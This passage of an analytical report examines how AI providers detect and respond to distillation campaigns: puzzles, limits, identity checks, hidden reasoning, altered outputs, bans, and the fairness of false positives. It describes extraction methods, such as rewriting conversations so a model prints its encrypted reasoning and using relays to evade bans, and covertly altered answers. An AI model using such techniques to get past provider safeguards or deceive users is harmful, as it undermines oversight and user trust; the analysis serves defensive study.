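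MiniMax allegedly went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose is to collect conversations. That is plausible, but a reseller might offer the same selection because Chinese customers can already get Chinese models elsewhere.

Xiaomi offered one of its models free for a trial period, and most of its requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi used the offer to attract developers whose conversations it could replay to Claude. These developers had never tried to reach Claude, and many had come through services that are popular in the United States and Europe.

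All this limits what a provider can conclude from linking accounts. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to a reseller doesn't identify a single laboratory behind it or show who wrote a particular request. When a provider bans a relay's accounts, it cuts off the distillers, customers who knowingly bought unauthorised access, and people who thought they were using Kimi. When the relay uses a stolen API key, the ban also cuts off the key's rightful owner.

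### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little in the coverage of these cases. According to TechInformed, requests for comment on the February accusations had gone unanswered when it published. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's claims but reported no reply. This silence is weak evidence of whether the accusations are true, since a company accused by a foreign government and its competitors may see little to gain from arguing.

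Critics have mostly accused the providers of a double standard. The Decoder found it ironic that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's February accusations with the company's $1.5 billion settlement in 2025 with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 500,000 works, at around $3,000 each. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic has a right to complain, but not to whether it identified the accounts correctly.

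The providers' interests affect how far to trust evidence that only they have seen. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and that rivals' apparent progress depends significantly on abilities taken from American models. 新智元 reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls. Both companies therefore gain politically if people think distillation is widespread and effective.

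The claim about rivals' progress is harder to support than the claim that the campaigns took place. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the campaigns could well have been effective. But the accused companies also train on other data and do their own research, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of their progress came from distillation. If Lambert is right that most startups have distilled to some degree, distillation alone can't explain why these particular laboratories did so well.

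### How much outsiders can check

The reports cover only campaigns that providers noticed. Anthropic's February total was 16 million exchanges, and the periods in its September report add up to about 190 million. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have got better at finding it. Undetected campaigns were probably less repetitive and less concentrated than the reported ones, so a provider that built its detectors only around known cases would tend to miss the same kinds again. A provider could estimate its detection rate by running its own test campaigns against its live monitors.

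The reports also don't include an error rate. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but it doesn't estimate how many of the accounts it linked to each company belonged to someone else. Such mistakes are likely, at least for individual accounts, because traffic was mixed. Some of the exchanges may not have been distillation. Alibaba also used Claude for research and software development, for instance, and Moonshot may have kept only part of what it relayed.

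Anthropic and OpenAI each accused Moonshot based on activity on their own services, so the evidence against it is stronger than one company's accusation. But providers share information about these campaigns, and the US agencies may have used the same companies' data, so the accusations from Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies don't count as three independent investigations. Anthropic's comparison of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans is one of the few pieces of evidence that an outsider could partly reconstruct.

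The logs contain private conversations, including names, passwords and company documents, so providers can't simply publish them. Providers could let an independent auditor examine a random sample of the accounts in confidence and report how many of the attributions are correct, which would give an estimate of precision.

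## What providers do to suspected accounts, and how well it works

A provider that suspects an account can do many things short of closing it. The mildest responses make each query slightly more expensive, and an honest customer may hardly notice them. The table lists responses from the mildest to a ban, each of which has a rough counterpart in dealing or betting.

| Response | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
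|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost of a query | A dealer's wider spread | The dealer keeps the extra money |
| Limit volume | A bookmaker's lower stake factor | The bookmaker knows the most it can lose on each bet |
| Verify identity | A dealer who trades only with known clients | The dealer can still score a known client by later prices |
| Withhold the most valuable output | Limits in some betting markets only | The provider usually withholds the output from everyone |
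| Alter the output | A worse price for one client | The client can see the price and refuse it |
| Ban the account | A closed betting account | A banned operator may have thousands of other accounts |

### Raising the cost of each query

In 2022, Dziedzic, Kaleem, Papernot and a fourth colleague proposed that customers' computers should have to solve a puzzle before they receive an answer. Engineers first used such puzzles, known as proof of work, to protect servers from floods of traffic. The server sends a string of text, and the customer's computer must find an ending for it so that a hash of the whole string, written in binary, begins with a set number of zeros. A hash is a string of digits calculated from a text. Nobody can predict it without calculating it, so the computer has to try one ending after another. For z zeros, this takes 2ᶻ attempts on average, but the server can check the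 solution with a single calculation.

The puzzle gets harder as the query reveals more about the data behind the model. Dziedzic and colleagues measure this with PATE, a technique from privacy research in which many models, each trained on a different part of the data, vote on the answer. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about any one part, so the puzzle is easy. A split vote makes it harder. Ordinary queries tend to resemble the training data, so the models usually agree on them, but they are more likely to disagree on extraction queries.

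In experiments with proof-of-work puzzles, legitimate users waited at most twice as long, a limit that the provider can adjust, while one extraction attack took 100 times as long. If a query normally takes one second, the attacker must spend about 99 more seconds solving the puzzle. Making a one-second puzzle that much harder requires only six or seven more zero bits.

This is close to a dealer's wider spread, except that the amount of computing required depends on the query rather than on the average customer. In that respect it is more like Shin's bookmaker, who adds most to the price of the bets that insiders could exploit best. The answers stay accurate, but the computing is wasted, so it can't compensate the provider for its losses to adversarial users. As alternatives, Dziedzic and colleagues mention making customers wait instead of compute, or charging more money for queries that reveal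 more.

The defence would be hard to transfer to large language models. PATE needs many separately trained models, which would be extremely expensive, and a distiller's queries can look like anyone else's. The puzzles might also be too cheap to deter distillers. If MiniMax had needed 99 seconds of computing for each of its 13 million exchanges, the total would have been about 357,500 hours on one processor core, which would cost $14,300 at an assumed 4 cents an hour. Puzzles ten times as long would add about a cent to each answer.

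More recent defences mostly take other forms. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists rate limits, monitoring for coordinated activity, legal action, watermarks and altered answers, but not puzzles. Anthropic has made probing more expensive by charging for some of the requests it blocks.

### Limiting volume

Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). These customers can keep using Claude, but on a smaller scale, like bettors under a stake limit.

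A limit on each account restricts a campaign only if the operator can't add accounts. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign sent about 850 exchanges per account through roughly 3,500 accounts. A daily limit of 85 exchanges per account would have cut that traffic by 90%, or forced the operator to use 35,000 accounts to maintain it. That number seems feasible, since Anthropic has seen one reseller run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The same limit would have had little effect on Moonshot's low-volume relay.

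Limits also reduce a distiller's benefit by less than they reduce its data, because the student model learns the most from the first queries. In Khilar's experiment, 10,000 queries raised a small student model's score on school mathematics by 15.9 percentage points, and 1,000 raised it by 7.5. A limit that removed 90% of the queries would therefore have removed only about half of the gain. A student learning a harder skill might need more data before it improved at all, in which case a limit would remove more of the gain.

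#### Throttling at random to find connected accounts

A provider can also use limits to gather evidence. Khilar proposes slowing down, or throttling, a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether the group's work moves to other accounts. If it does, the same operator probably controls both sets of accounts.

Suppose the provider randomly picks six of twelve weeks in which to throttle the group, and compares how many mathematical queries all other accounts send in those weeks and in the other six. There are 924 ways to choose six weeks out of twelve, and the provider can calculate the difference each would have given. If throttling has no effect on the other accounts' queries, the chance that the real schedule gives one of the nine largest differences is 9/924, or just under 1%.

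Unlike the detectors described earlier, this test has a false-alarm rate that follows from the provider's random choice, so the provider doesn't need to know what ordinary traffic looks like. School exams, for example, can increase the number of mathematical queries, but that increase will match a random schedule only by chance.

In Khilar's simulations, false alarms stayed at the intended rate on real traffic that changed from week to week, and the test caught every campaign that moved its throttled work to other accounts. But the test only shows that accounts are connected, which doesn't mean their owner is doing anything wrong. It also flagged 82% to 98% of legitimate teams with automatic failover, which keeps a service running by switching to another account when one stops responding.

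Some evidence suggests that real campaigns would react as the test requires. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese AI companies switch automatically between access routes when a provider tries to block them. However, these companies also spread their work across several providers. If the throttled work moves to a competitor's model, the provider running the test will see no increase in its own traffic.

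Random throttling is also slow, since twelve weekly periods take almost three months. In that time, the mathematics campaign in Khilar's experiments would send nearly 20,000 queries at its normal pace. The provider would also slow down any legitimate accounts in the group for half of those weeks. The method seems best suited to a long campaign that the provider already suspects but whose accounts it can't link through payment or device data.

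### Verifying identity

A provider can ask a suspected customer for proof of identity, or ask everyone for it before granting fuller access. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Distillers set up false accounts most often through these routes, perhaps because they tend to offer discounts or looser limits. Anthropic didn't say how many false accounts the stricter checks stopped.

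A simple formula shows what verification can achieve. If an answer costs p, opening an account costs k, and an account collects n answers before the provider closes it, each answer costs the operator

p + k/n.

Accounts in the first three campaigns Anthropic reported averaged just under 700 exchanges. If a replacement account costs $5, it adds less than a cent to the cost of each answer. If an identity check raises the price to $50, the account adds about 7 cents per answer, and a network of 20,000 accounts costs $1 million instead of $100,000. These prices are invented, but the formula k/n shows why these measures work better together. Verification raises the cost of an account (k), while usage limits and quick bans reduce the number of answers it yields (n).

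Verification is less effective against someone who needs only four answers. At $50 an account, they would pay $12.50 more per answer, which may not deter a person planning a serious crime. Knowing that the provider could give their name to the police might deter them.

A verified identity also doesn't show what a customer intends to do. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and such a company may have genuine registration papers. Thieves can steal the API keys of customers who passed every check. Strict verification may also increase demand for accounts in other people's names. The British gambling regulator fears that betting restrictions have this effect.

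### Withholding the most valuable output

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This working is especially valuable to a distiller because it shows the student model how to break a problem into steps. Providers have done more to protect it than any other output.

Providers have withheld other outputs before. Libon and colleagues recount that many APIs used to return the probability of each token, until providers restricted this because of the risk of extraction. They also report that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and that Anthropic has summarised Claude's since Claude 4. A bookmaker does something similar when it limits bets on lower-division corners but leaves the main markets open.

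A summary of the model's reasoning still gives a distiller the answer and an outline of the method, so it probably reduces what a student model can learn but doesn't eliminate it. It also makes answers harder for legitimate customers to check, because they see less of how the model reached them.

#### Tying the reasoning to one conversation and one account

A summary doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Claude's API therefore gives the customer an encrypted copy of that reasoning, called a thinking block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message. Claude can read the block even though the customer can't. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers exploited this by changing the conversation around a block so that Claude would print the reasoning inside it.

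Anthropic has responded by tying each block to where it came from:

- Its context. The API checks that a block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the block and lets Claude answer without it.
- The model. A less capable model with weaker safeguards can't read the reasoning of a more advanced one.
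- The account. On several of the newest models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use the block. If Anthropic bans an account, its operator can't move the stored conversations to a new one and continue with the reasoning intact.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation, the API can also ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing, even when another account sends them.

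The check on context first applied only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because distillation-related abuse was most concentrated among new accounts. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. This resembles the approach suggested earlier for identities that are easy to create, in which newcomers start with tighter restrictions, except that here the restrictions later spread to established customers.

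These rules don't require the provider to identify anyone, so a relay with 5,000 ordinary-looking accounts faces the same restriction on each of them. The rules also cover customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose requests Anthropic may not be able to examine. However, legitimate software sometimes edits earlier messages too, for example to shorten a long conversation. Developers of such software have to change it or accept that Claude will lose some of its earlier reasoning and may use more tokens.

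Radar Digital reports that Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to look for requests designed to recover protected reasoning. Two-stage systems generally run a check that needs little compute on all traffic, then a more careful one on whatever the first check flags. If the first stage wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the system blocks one legitimate request in 1,000.

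#### How far extraction fell

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the company's figure for extracted reasoning tokens as "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the same range.

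The figure is Anthropic's estimate for its own platform, and it can't fully account for extraction that Anthropic doesn't detect. Suppose distillers took 100 million tokens a day and Anthropic could detect 90 million of them. If its defences stopped 99% of the extraction it could detect and none of the rest, it would report a fall of 99%, when the true fall was 89%. In practice the gap may be smaller, because the rules on thinking blocks also restrict distillers whom Anthropic hasn't detected. The estimate also leaves out distillers who moved to another company's model.

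It is hard to tell which measure had the most effect, because Anthropic introduced them at different times. The fall also came soon after Anthropic and the US government publicly accused several of the companies involved, which may have made some of them more cautious. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new defences together, and doesn't know how long the results will last.

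A 90% fall in extracted reasoning may also reduce what rivals learn by less than 90%. Khilar's student model kept almost half of its gain with a tenth of the queries, and distillers can still train on the answers and summaries. Even so, this is the strongest result any provider has reported for the responses covered here, and most of the measures behind it could plausibly work without catching each distiller.

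### Altering the answers

A provider can make an output less useful for training instead of withholding it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to reduce what the distillers gain. Whether a provider should do this secretly depends on fairness and security, and on whether it works.

#### How an answer can teach less

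The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025. A language model gives every possible next token a score and then picks one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. Antidistillation sampling changes the scores:

new score = old score + λ × d.

Here d estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, using a small stand-in student that the provider runs, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the model would choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the second is worse for a student to train on. If λ × d is 0.69 for the second word and zero for the first, the second word's weight doubles, and the probabilities become 43% and 57%. A reader may find either word acceptable, but thousands of such choices make the text less useful for training a student.

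Altering an answer to hinder distillation also makes the answer worse. At the settings that Libon and colleagues studied, the method reduced a student model's accuracy by about 40%, but it also reduced the protected model's accuracy by 20%. That would be a large loss to impose on every customer, which is one reason to alter answers only for suspected distillers.

Accuracy doesn't measure all of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that, under the method, a model could answer an English question correctly after its reasoning had switched into another language. A distiller would notice the switch, as would a customer who reads the reasoning.

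Newer methods are designed to avoid such visible traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters the model's reasoning, drawing on research showing that a few sentences in a chain of reasoning matter far more than the rest. Student models trained on the altered reasoning did worse, though the text remained coherent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the model has produced it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten choices per question, this reduced a student model's accuracy to about 10%, close to guessing, while the protected model's accuracy rose.

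#### Why the results may be too optimistic

These results depend on what the researchers assume about the distiller. According to Libon and colleagues, a group at ETH Zurich, evaluations of such defences have almost always assumed someone who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. They argue that a proper test should specify three things:

- how many queries the distiller can send
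- how many different questions the distiller has
- which features of the API the distiller can use.

A later study tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school mathematics problems, using the same models and training method as the original study. Basic cleaning of the collected text, which takes no extra queries, recovered much of the student model's lost accuracy. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the defence's five settings. When the distiller could also use an input feature that some APIs offer, the student recovered almost completely at all five with larger query budgets. Depending on these assumptions about the distiller, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent.

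Libon and colleagues argue that if the defence makes answers less accurate, honest customers will sometimes have to ask again, so the provider has to allow for repeated questions. A stronger defence means allowing more of them, and a distiller can use them to undo the defence. When they gave the distiller as many attempts as an honest customer would need, that was enough for a nearly complete recovery at the stronger settings.

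This argument applies best to mathematics, where a distiller with an answer key can discard wrong answers and ask again. It is harder to tell which of two legal memos has been altered. Libon and colleagues also studied only one defence in detail, so their results don't show that the newer methods fail in the same way. But they are a good reason to distrust any figure for such a defence reported without a description of the attacker. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the related concern that some defences look effective straight after distillation but fail once the student trains further by trial and error.

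Real distillers probably check the answers they collect. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect, partly to detect countermeasures. A distiller who finds altered answers can discard them and switch accounts, in which case the provider has revealed its suspicion without doing the distiller much harm. But checking takes time, and even the suspicion that some answers are altered could make a distiller's whole collection less valuable.

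#### Measures already in use, and marks that last

Some providers already change what they send. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showing that the API silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A model trained on a record of such a session might learn to use tools that don't exist.

A provider can also alter its answers by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but the provider can test for. If a rival's model reproduces the pattern, it has probably learned from the provider's outputs. This could work somewhat like a dealer's markouts, with a later event confirming or weakening an earlier suspicion. But the provider would get that confirmation only after the rival had released its model, and it wouldn't identify the accounts responsible unless the provider had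 marked their answers differently.

Khilar mentions two further ideas from 2026 that don't require detecting anyone. One sets traps in the knowledge an extractor collects. The other controls the randomness in a model's answers so that a distiller gains less from spreading queries over many accounts.

### Banning accounts

A ban stops an account completely but may not stop its operator. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of a campaign's start. None of the detectors tested on weekly traffic could work nearly that fast.

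Acting quickly against an account raises k/n in the earlier formula, because the account collects fewer answers before it has to be replaced. At the average rate per account on Alibaba's busiest day, an account would collect about 70 answers in two hours. If replacing it cost $5, that would add about 7 cents to the cost of each answer, ten times as much as if it had collected 700. A large campaign can still collect a lot in that time. At Alibaba's peak rate, it would collect 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's entire campaign in February.

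The word "often" also allows for exceptions, which may account for most of the harm. Suppose Anthropic stops nine out of ten campaigns after two hours, and the tenth runs for 30 days at the same rate. The tenth would collect about 98% of all the exchanges. The total time that campaigns stay active, weighted by their traffic, would therefore measure success better than how quickly the typical campaign ends.

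How well a ban works against someone seeking help with a serious crime depends mainly on how many requests they need. If a monitor catches 3% of harmful requests, independently of each other, and the provider bans the user at the first detection, a person who needs 200 requests has a 99.8% chance of being caught before finishing, while someone who needs four has an 11% chance. Even the 99.8% figure holds only if the provider can recognise the person under a new account, since otherwise they can continue from where they stopped.

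An operator whose account is banned also learns that something exposed it, and the provider can learn nothing more from that account. A provider may therefore prefer to wait until it has found the rest of the network and then close every account at once. During the wait, the operator keeps collecting answers, and how many depends on the campaign. In one extra day, Moonshot's relay would have collected about 30,000 more answers, and Alibaba's campaign at its peak would have collected nearly 3 million.

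## False positives and fairness to legitimate users

A provider that closes the wrong account may take a legitimate customer's product offline without slowing any adversarial user. How often this happens depends on more than the test's accuracy, because adversarial users are rare and legitimate customers send many requests.

### When most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are adversarial, and that a test detects 90% of them.

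| False-positive rate | Adversarial accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

A test that wrongly flags only one legitimate account in 1,000 still flags more legitimate accounts than adversarial ones. The provider also has to guess how many accounts are adversarial. If only 100 of the million accounts were, precision in the middle row would drop from 47% to 8%.

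Whether 47% is good enough depends on what the provider does next. Let w be the harm of acting against a legitimate account, and h the harm of leaving an adversarial one alone. Acting does less harm on average if the probability that the account is adversarial is above

w/(w + h).

The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful ban is ten times as bad as a missed adversary, the provider should ban an account only when the probability that it is adversarial is above 10/11, or 91%. An identity check harms an honest customer much less, and if it is a fifth as bad as a missed adversary, the threshold falls to 17%. A flag from the 0.1% test could therefore justify an identity check but not a ban.

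### One mistake in a thousand requests

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per request is much worse for customers than 0.1% per account. If errors are independent, the chance that a legitimate customer gets at least one false flag in 1,000 requests is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, a legitimate user has about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once after 100 requests and almost a 100% chance after 10,000. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would eventually ban nearly all its busiest customers.

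Anthropic has published a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its reasoning-extraction classifier, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The report doesn't give the unit, but providers normally measure such classifiers by request. If the rate were exactly 0.1% of requests, a developer who sent 1,000 requests a day would have one wrongly blocked each day on average. The true rate may be much lower.

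Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for blocked requests if it measures a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the safeguard that blocked them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers, lists three categories of blocked requests that customers pay for: biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract reasoning. Requests blocked for cyber harm are free, which suggests that Anthropic makes more mistakes on cybersecurity work or is less sure of its error rate there.

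The charge for a blocked request is usually small. At an assumed price of $10 per million input tokens, a 400-token request costs 0.4 cents, and one that includes a 100,000-token coding session costs $1. The charge is also a weak deterrent, since someone who tried 12,000 variants of a 400-token extraction prompt would pay about $48. Its main effect is that failed attempts are no longer free. Anthropic could spare most honest customers by waiving the charge for each account's first few blocks every month, although an operator with thousands of accounts would get thousands of waivers.

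Customers can have a blocked request sent automatically to another Claude model, and they pay for both attempts if the block was in a charged category. Later requests in that conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour, so a single false flag can mean an hour of answers from a weaker model, although each response includes the name of the model that wrote it.

#### Errors that hit the same customer repeatedly

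In practice, false positives are not independent. An average false positive rate of 0.1% could mean that every customer loses one request in 1,000, or that 1% of customers lose one request in ten and everyone else loses none.

Anthropic gives the example of a program that asks Claude to fill in a "reasoning" field before the answer, which developers often do to improve accuracy or to check the result. Such a program may trigger the extraction category. If the wording is in the standing instructions that the program attaches to every request, one line of code could get all of a product's requests blocked. Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt.

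It is unclear whether such a block counts as a false positive. The classifier was right that the request asked for the model's reasoning, but the developer did not intend to train a rival model. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate when measured by request and a higher one when measured by customer.

### Who is likely to be flagged by mistake

Teams that evaluate models are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged, since Khilar's monitor flagged ordinary benchmark runs about as often as distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists common ways of extracting a model's chain of reasoning and notes that each can also have a benign purpose. Harmless work by machine-learning researchers can also be flagged under the category for competing models.

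Security researchers send the same requests as attackers, and the probe described earlier flagged benign sessions from a red-teaming company far more often than ordinary programming sessions. A start-up launching a product may go straight to maximum use, which the US agencies treat as a warning sign. Providers can clear some of these customers with evidence from outside the prompts, such as a published benchmark, a contract to test a network, or a working app.

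People who share a network can be flagged because of what someone else on it does. Suppose 5,000 people at a university share a few network addresses, and one of them runs a distillation campaign through ten accounts. If the provider treats everyone at those addresses as linked, only 0.2% of the accounts it flags are adversarial. If it also requires a shared payment card, it might flag only the ten accounts and those of a few colleagues who use the same department card. Some banned users suspect they were banned for using a VPN, which hides a user's location, or for having several accounts on one device, but the provider didn't tell them the cause.

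Customers with ties to restricted countries need separate treatment. Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. A student in Shanghai who opens an account through a VPN breaks that rule, but this is very weak evidence of distillation. A Chinese student in Toronto breaks no rule, yet may have a Chinese bank card and log in from China during the holidays. If the provider counts every location ban as a case of distillation, it will overestimate the base rate of distillation among such customers and treat the next one more harshly.

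### What the published figures show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of bans it reverses. The latest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in the January 2026 and August 2025 editions and in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The appeal figures for late 2025 are as quoted in a developer's blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

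| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These bans cover every kind of violation. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, so those are probably a very small part of the total.

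Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes per ban or become more willing to correct them.

The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in that period, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the other bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes in total. That is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and many of the accounts may have been created in bulk by software. But some wrongly banned people give up, and reviewers can uphold a mistaken ban. Anthropic could narrow this range by carefully reviewing a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed. If 1% of bans were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would typically put the error rate between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

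The reversals also show that a low error rate can still affect many people. If Anthropic had 100 million legitimate accounts (an invented number), 42,000 wrongful bans would be a false-positive rate of only 0.04%.

Comparable figures for OpenAI are harder to find. The headline numbers in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child safety, not bans or appeals. OpenAI reports its moderation decisions in the European Union (EU) in separate data files. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that these files may count several actions for one piece of content, and that they list warnings under suspension of service. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate how many people lost access.

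Individual cases of wrongful restriction are poorly documented. The blog post that quotes Anthropic's appeal figures mentions reports of a company losing access to Claude across its whole organisation. One decision can evidently affect many employees, but the reports don't establish that this one was wrong. The 42,000 reversals are better evidence that mistakes happen, although they don't show who the customers were or why Anthropic suspected them.

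### Why a test can't be equally fair in every sense

A provider might try to be fair by making its test equally accurate for every group of customers. Suppose the test detects 90% of adversarial accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones in each of two groups of 100,000 accounts. Adversarial accounts make up 1% of one group and 0.1% of the other.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
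|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accounts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Adversarial accounts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 99 | about 100 |
| Precision | 90% | 47% |

An honest customer has the same chance of being flagged in either group, but a flag is much more likely to be false in the lower-risk group. To raise precision to 90% in that group without detecting fewer adversaries, the provider would have to cut its false-positive rate there to 0.01%. Honest customers in the higher-risk group would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as those in the lower-risk group.

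Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is unavoidable. The definitions of the rates imply that

false-positive rate = detection rate × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision,

where b is the base rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same detection rate and precision, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the test makes no false accusations at all.

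The argument grew out of a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. The software's developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both findings could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

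Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is that a score of 30% means a 30% risk in every group. The second is that people who go on to offend have the same average score in every group, and the third is the same requirement for people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly.

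An AI provider has good reason to equalise false-positive rates across groups when it restricts accounts automatically, because honest customers can't control how many adversarial users share their country or network. Reviewers still need to know the precision in each group, or they will trust flags in the lower-risk group too much. But if a provider bans flagged customers who are more than 91% likely to be adversarial and investigates the rest, two people with the same behaviour may be treated differently because they belong to different groups. If those groups are defined by nationality or ethnic origin, discrimination law may also forbid treating them differently.

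Better evidence makes the conflict much smaller. If the provider could cut the false-positive rate to 0.001% while still detecting 90% of adversaries, precision would be 99.9% in one group and 98.9% in the other. The provider should also estimate each group's base rate from random samples. If it investigates one group ten times as often, it will find more adversaries there even if the two groups are equally honest.

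### Reasons, reviews and appeals

A customer who knows the reason for a restriction can correct a mistake and sometimes fix the problem without an appeal. Claude's API names the category for most blocked requests, so a developer can find and remove, for example, a line that asks for reasoning. But an adversarial user can use the same information to change tactics. A reasonable compromise is to name the rule and the type of evidence, such as payment links or request content, but not the threshold or the exact signal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises less, since it says the company "may" notify a customer of its reasons. The company accepts appeals by email or through its support service.

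Warnings give an honest customer a chance to explain before losing access. In its report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns the user that the company may close the account. But someone collecting training data can respond to a warning by downloading what they have and switching accounts.

#### Human review

Human reviewers can catch errors that a classifier misses. In the example with a 0.1% false-positive rate, suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the adversarial accounts and clear 80% of the legitimate ones. They would ban 810 adversarial accounts and about 200 legitimate ones, which raises precision from 47% to 80%. At half an hour per account, one person would need almost six months to review all 1,899 flagged accounts. Reviewers who look only at the prompts will often repeat the classifier's mistakes. They also need to see evidence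 that could clear the customer.

OpenAI said that in 2024 the violations that could lead to a ban were typically identified through manual review. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in six months, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for just five minutes would take about 650 people working eight hours every day. A provider on this scale has to save human review for the customers who would lose most from a mistake, such as businesses with live products, and for cases with ambiguous evidence.

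#### Appeals

Appeals take less work than reviewing every ban because most banned users never file one. They also give the provider information it didn't have, such as a research plan or an explanation for a shared card. But they are slow. Anthropic says it replies as soon as it can but doesn't promise a deadline, and a banned company may lose customers while it waits. An operator with thousands of banned accounts can also flood the system with appeals.

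The provider can reduce the harm in the meantime. Anthropic lets people on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans export their data after a ban for violating its usage policy. A provider could also give a business a few days of limited service during an appeal, unless the suspected use is dangerous.

An outside body can check whether the provider handles appeals fairly only if it gets the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and online platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed to review the decision. An AI provider might be even more reluctant, since the evidence could include detection methods and other customers' conversations.

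#### Where the law requires these safeguards

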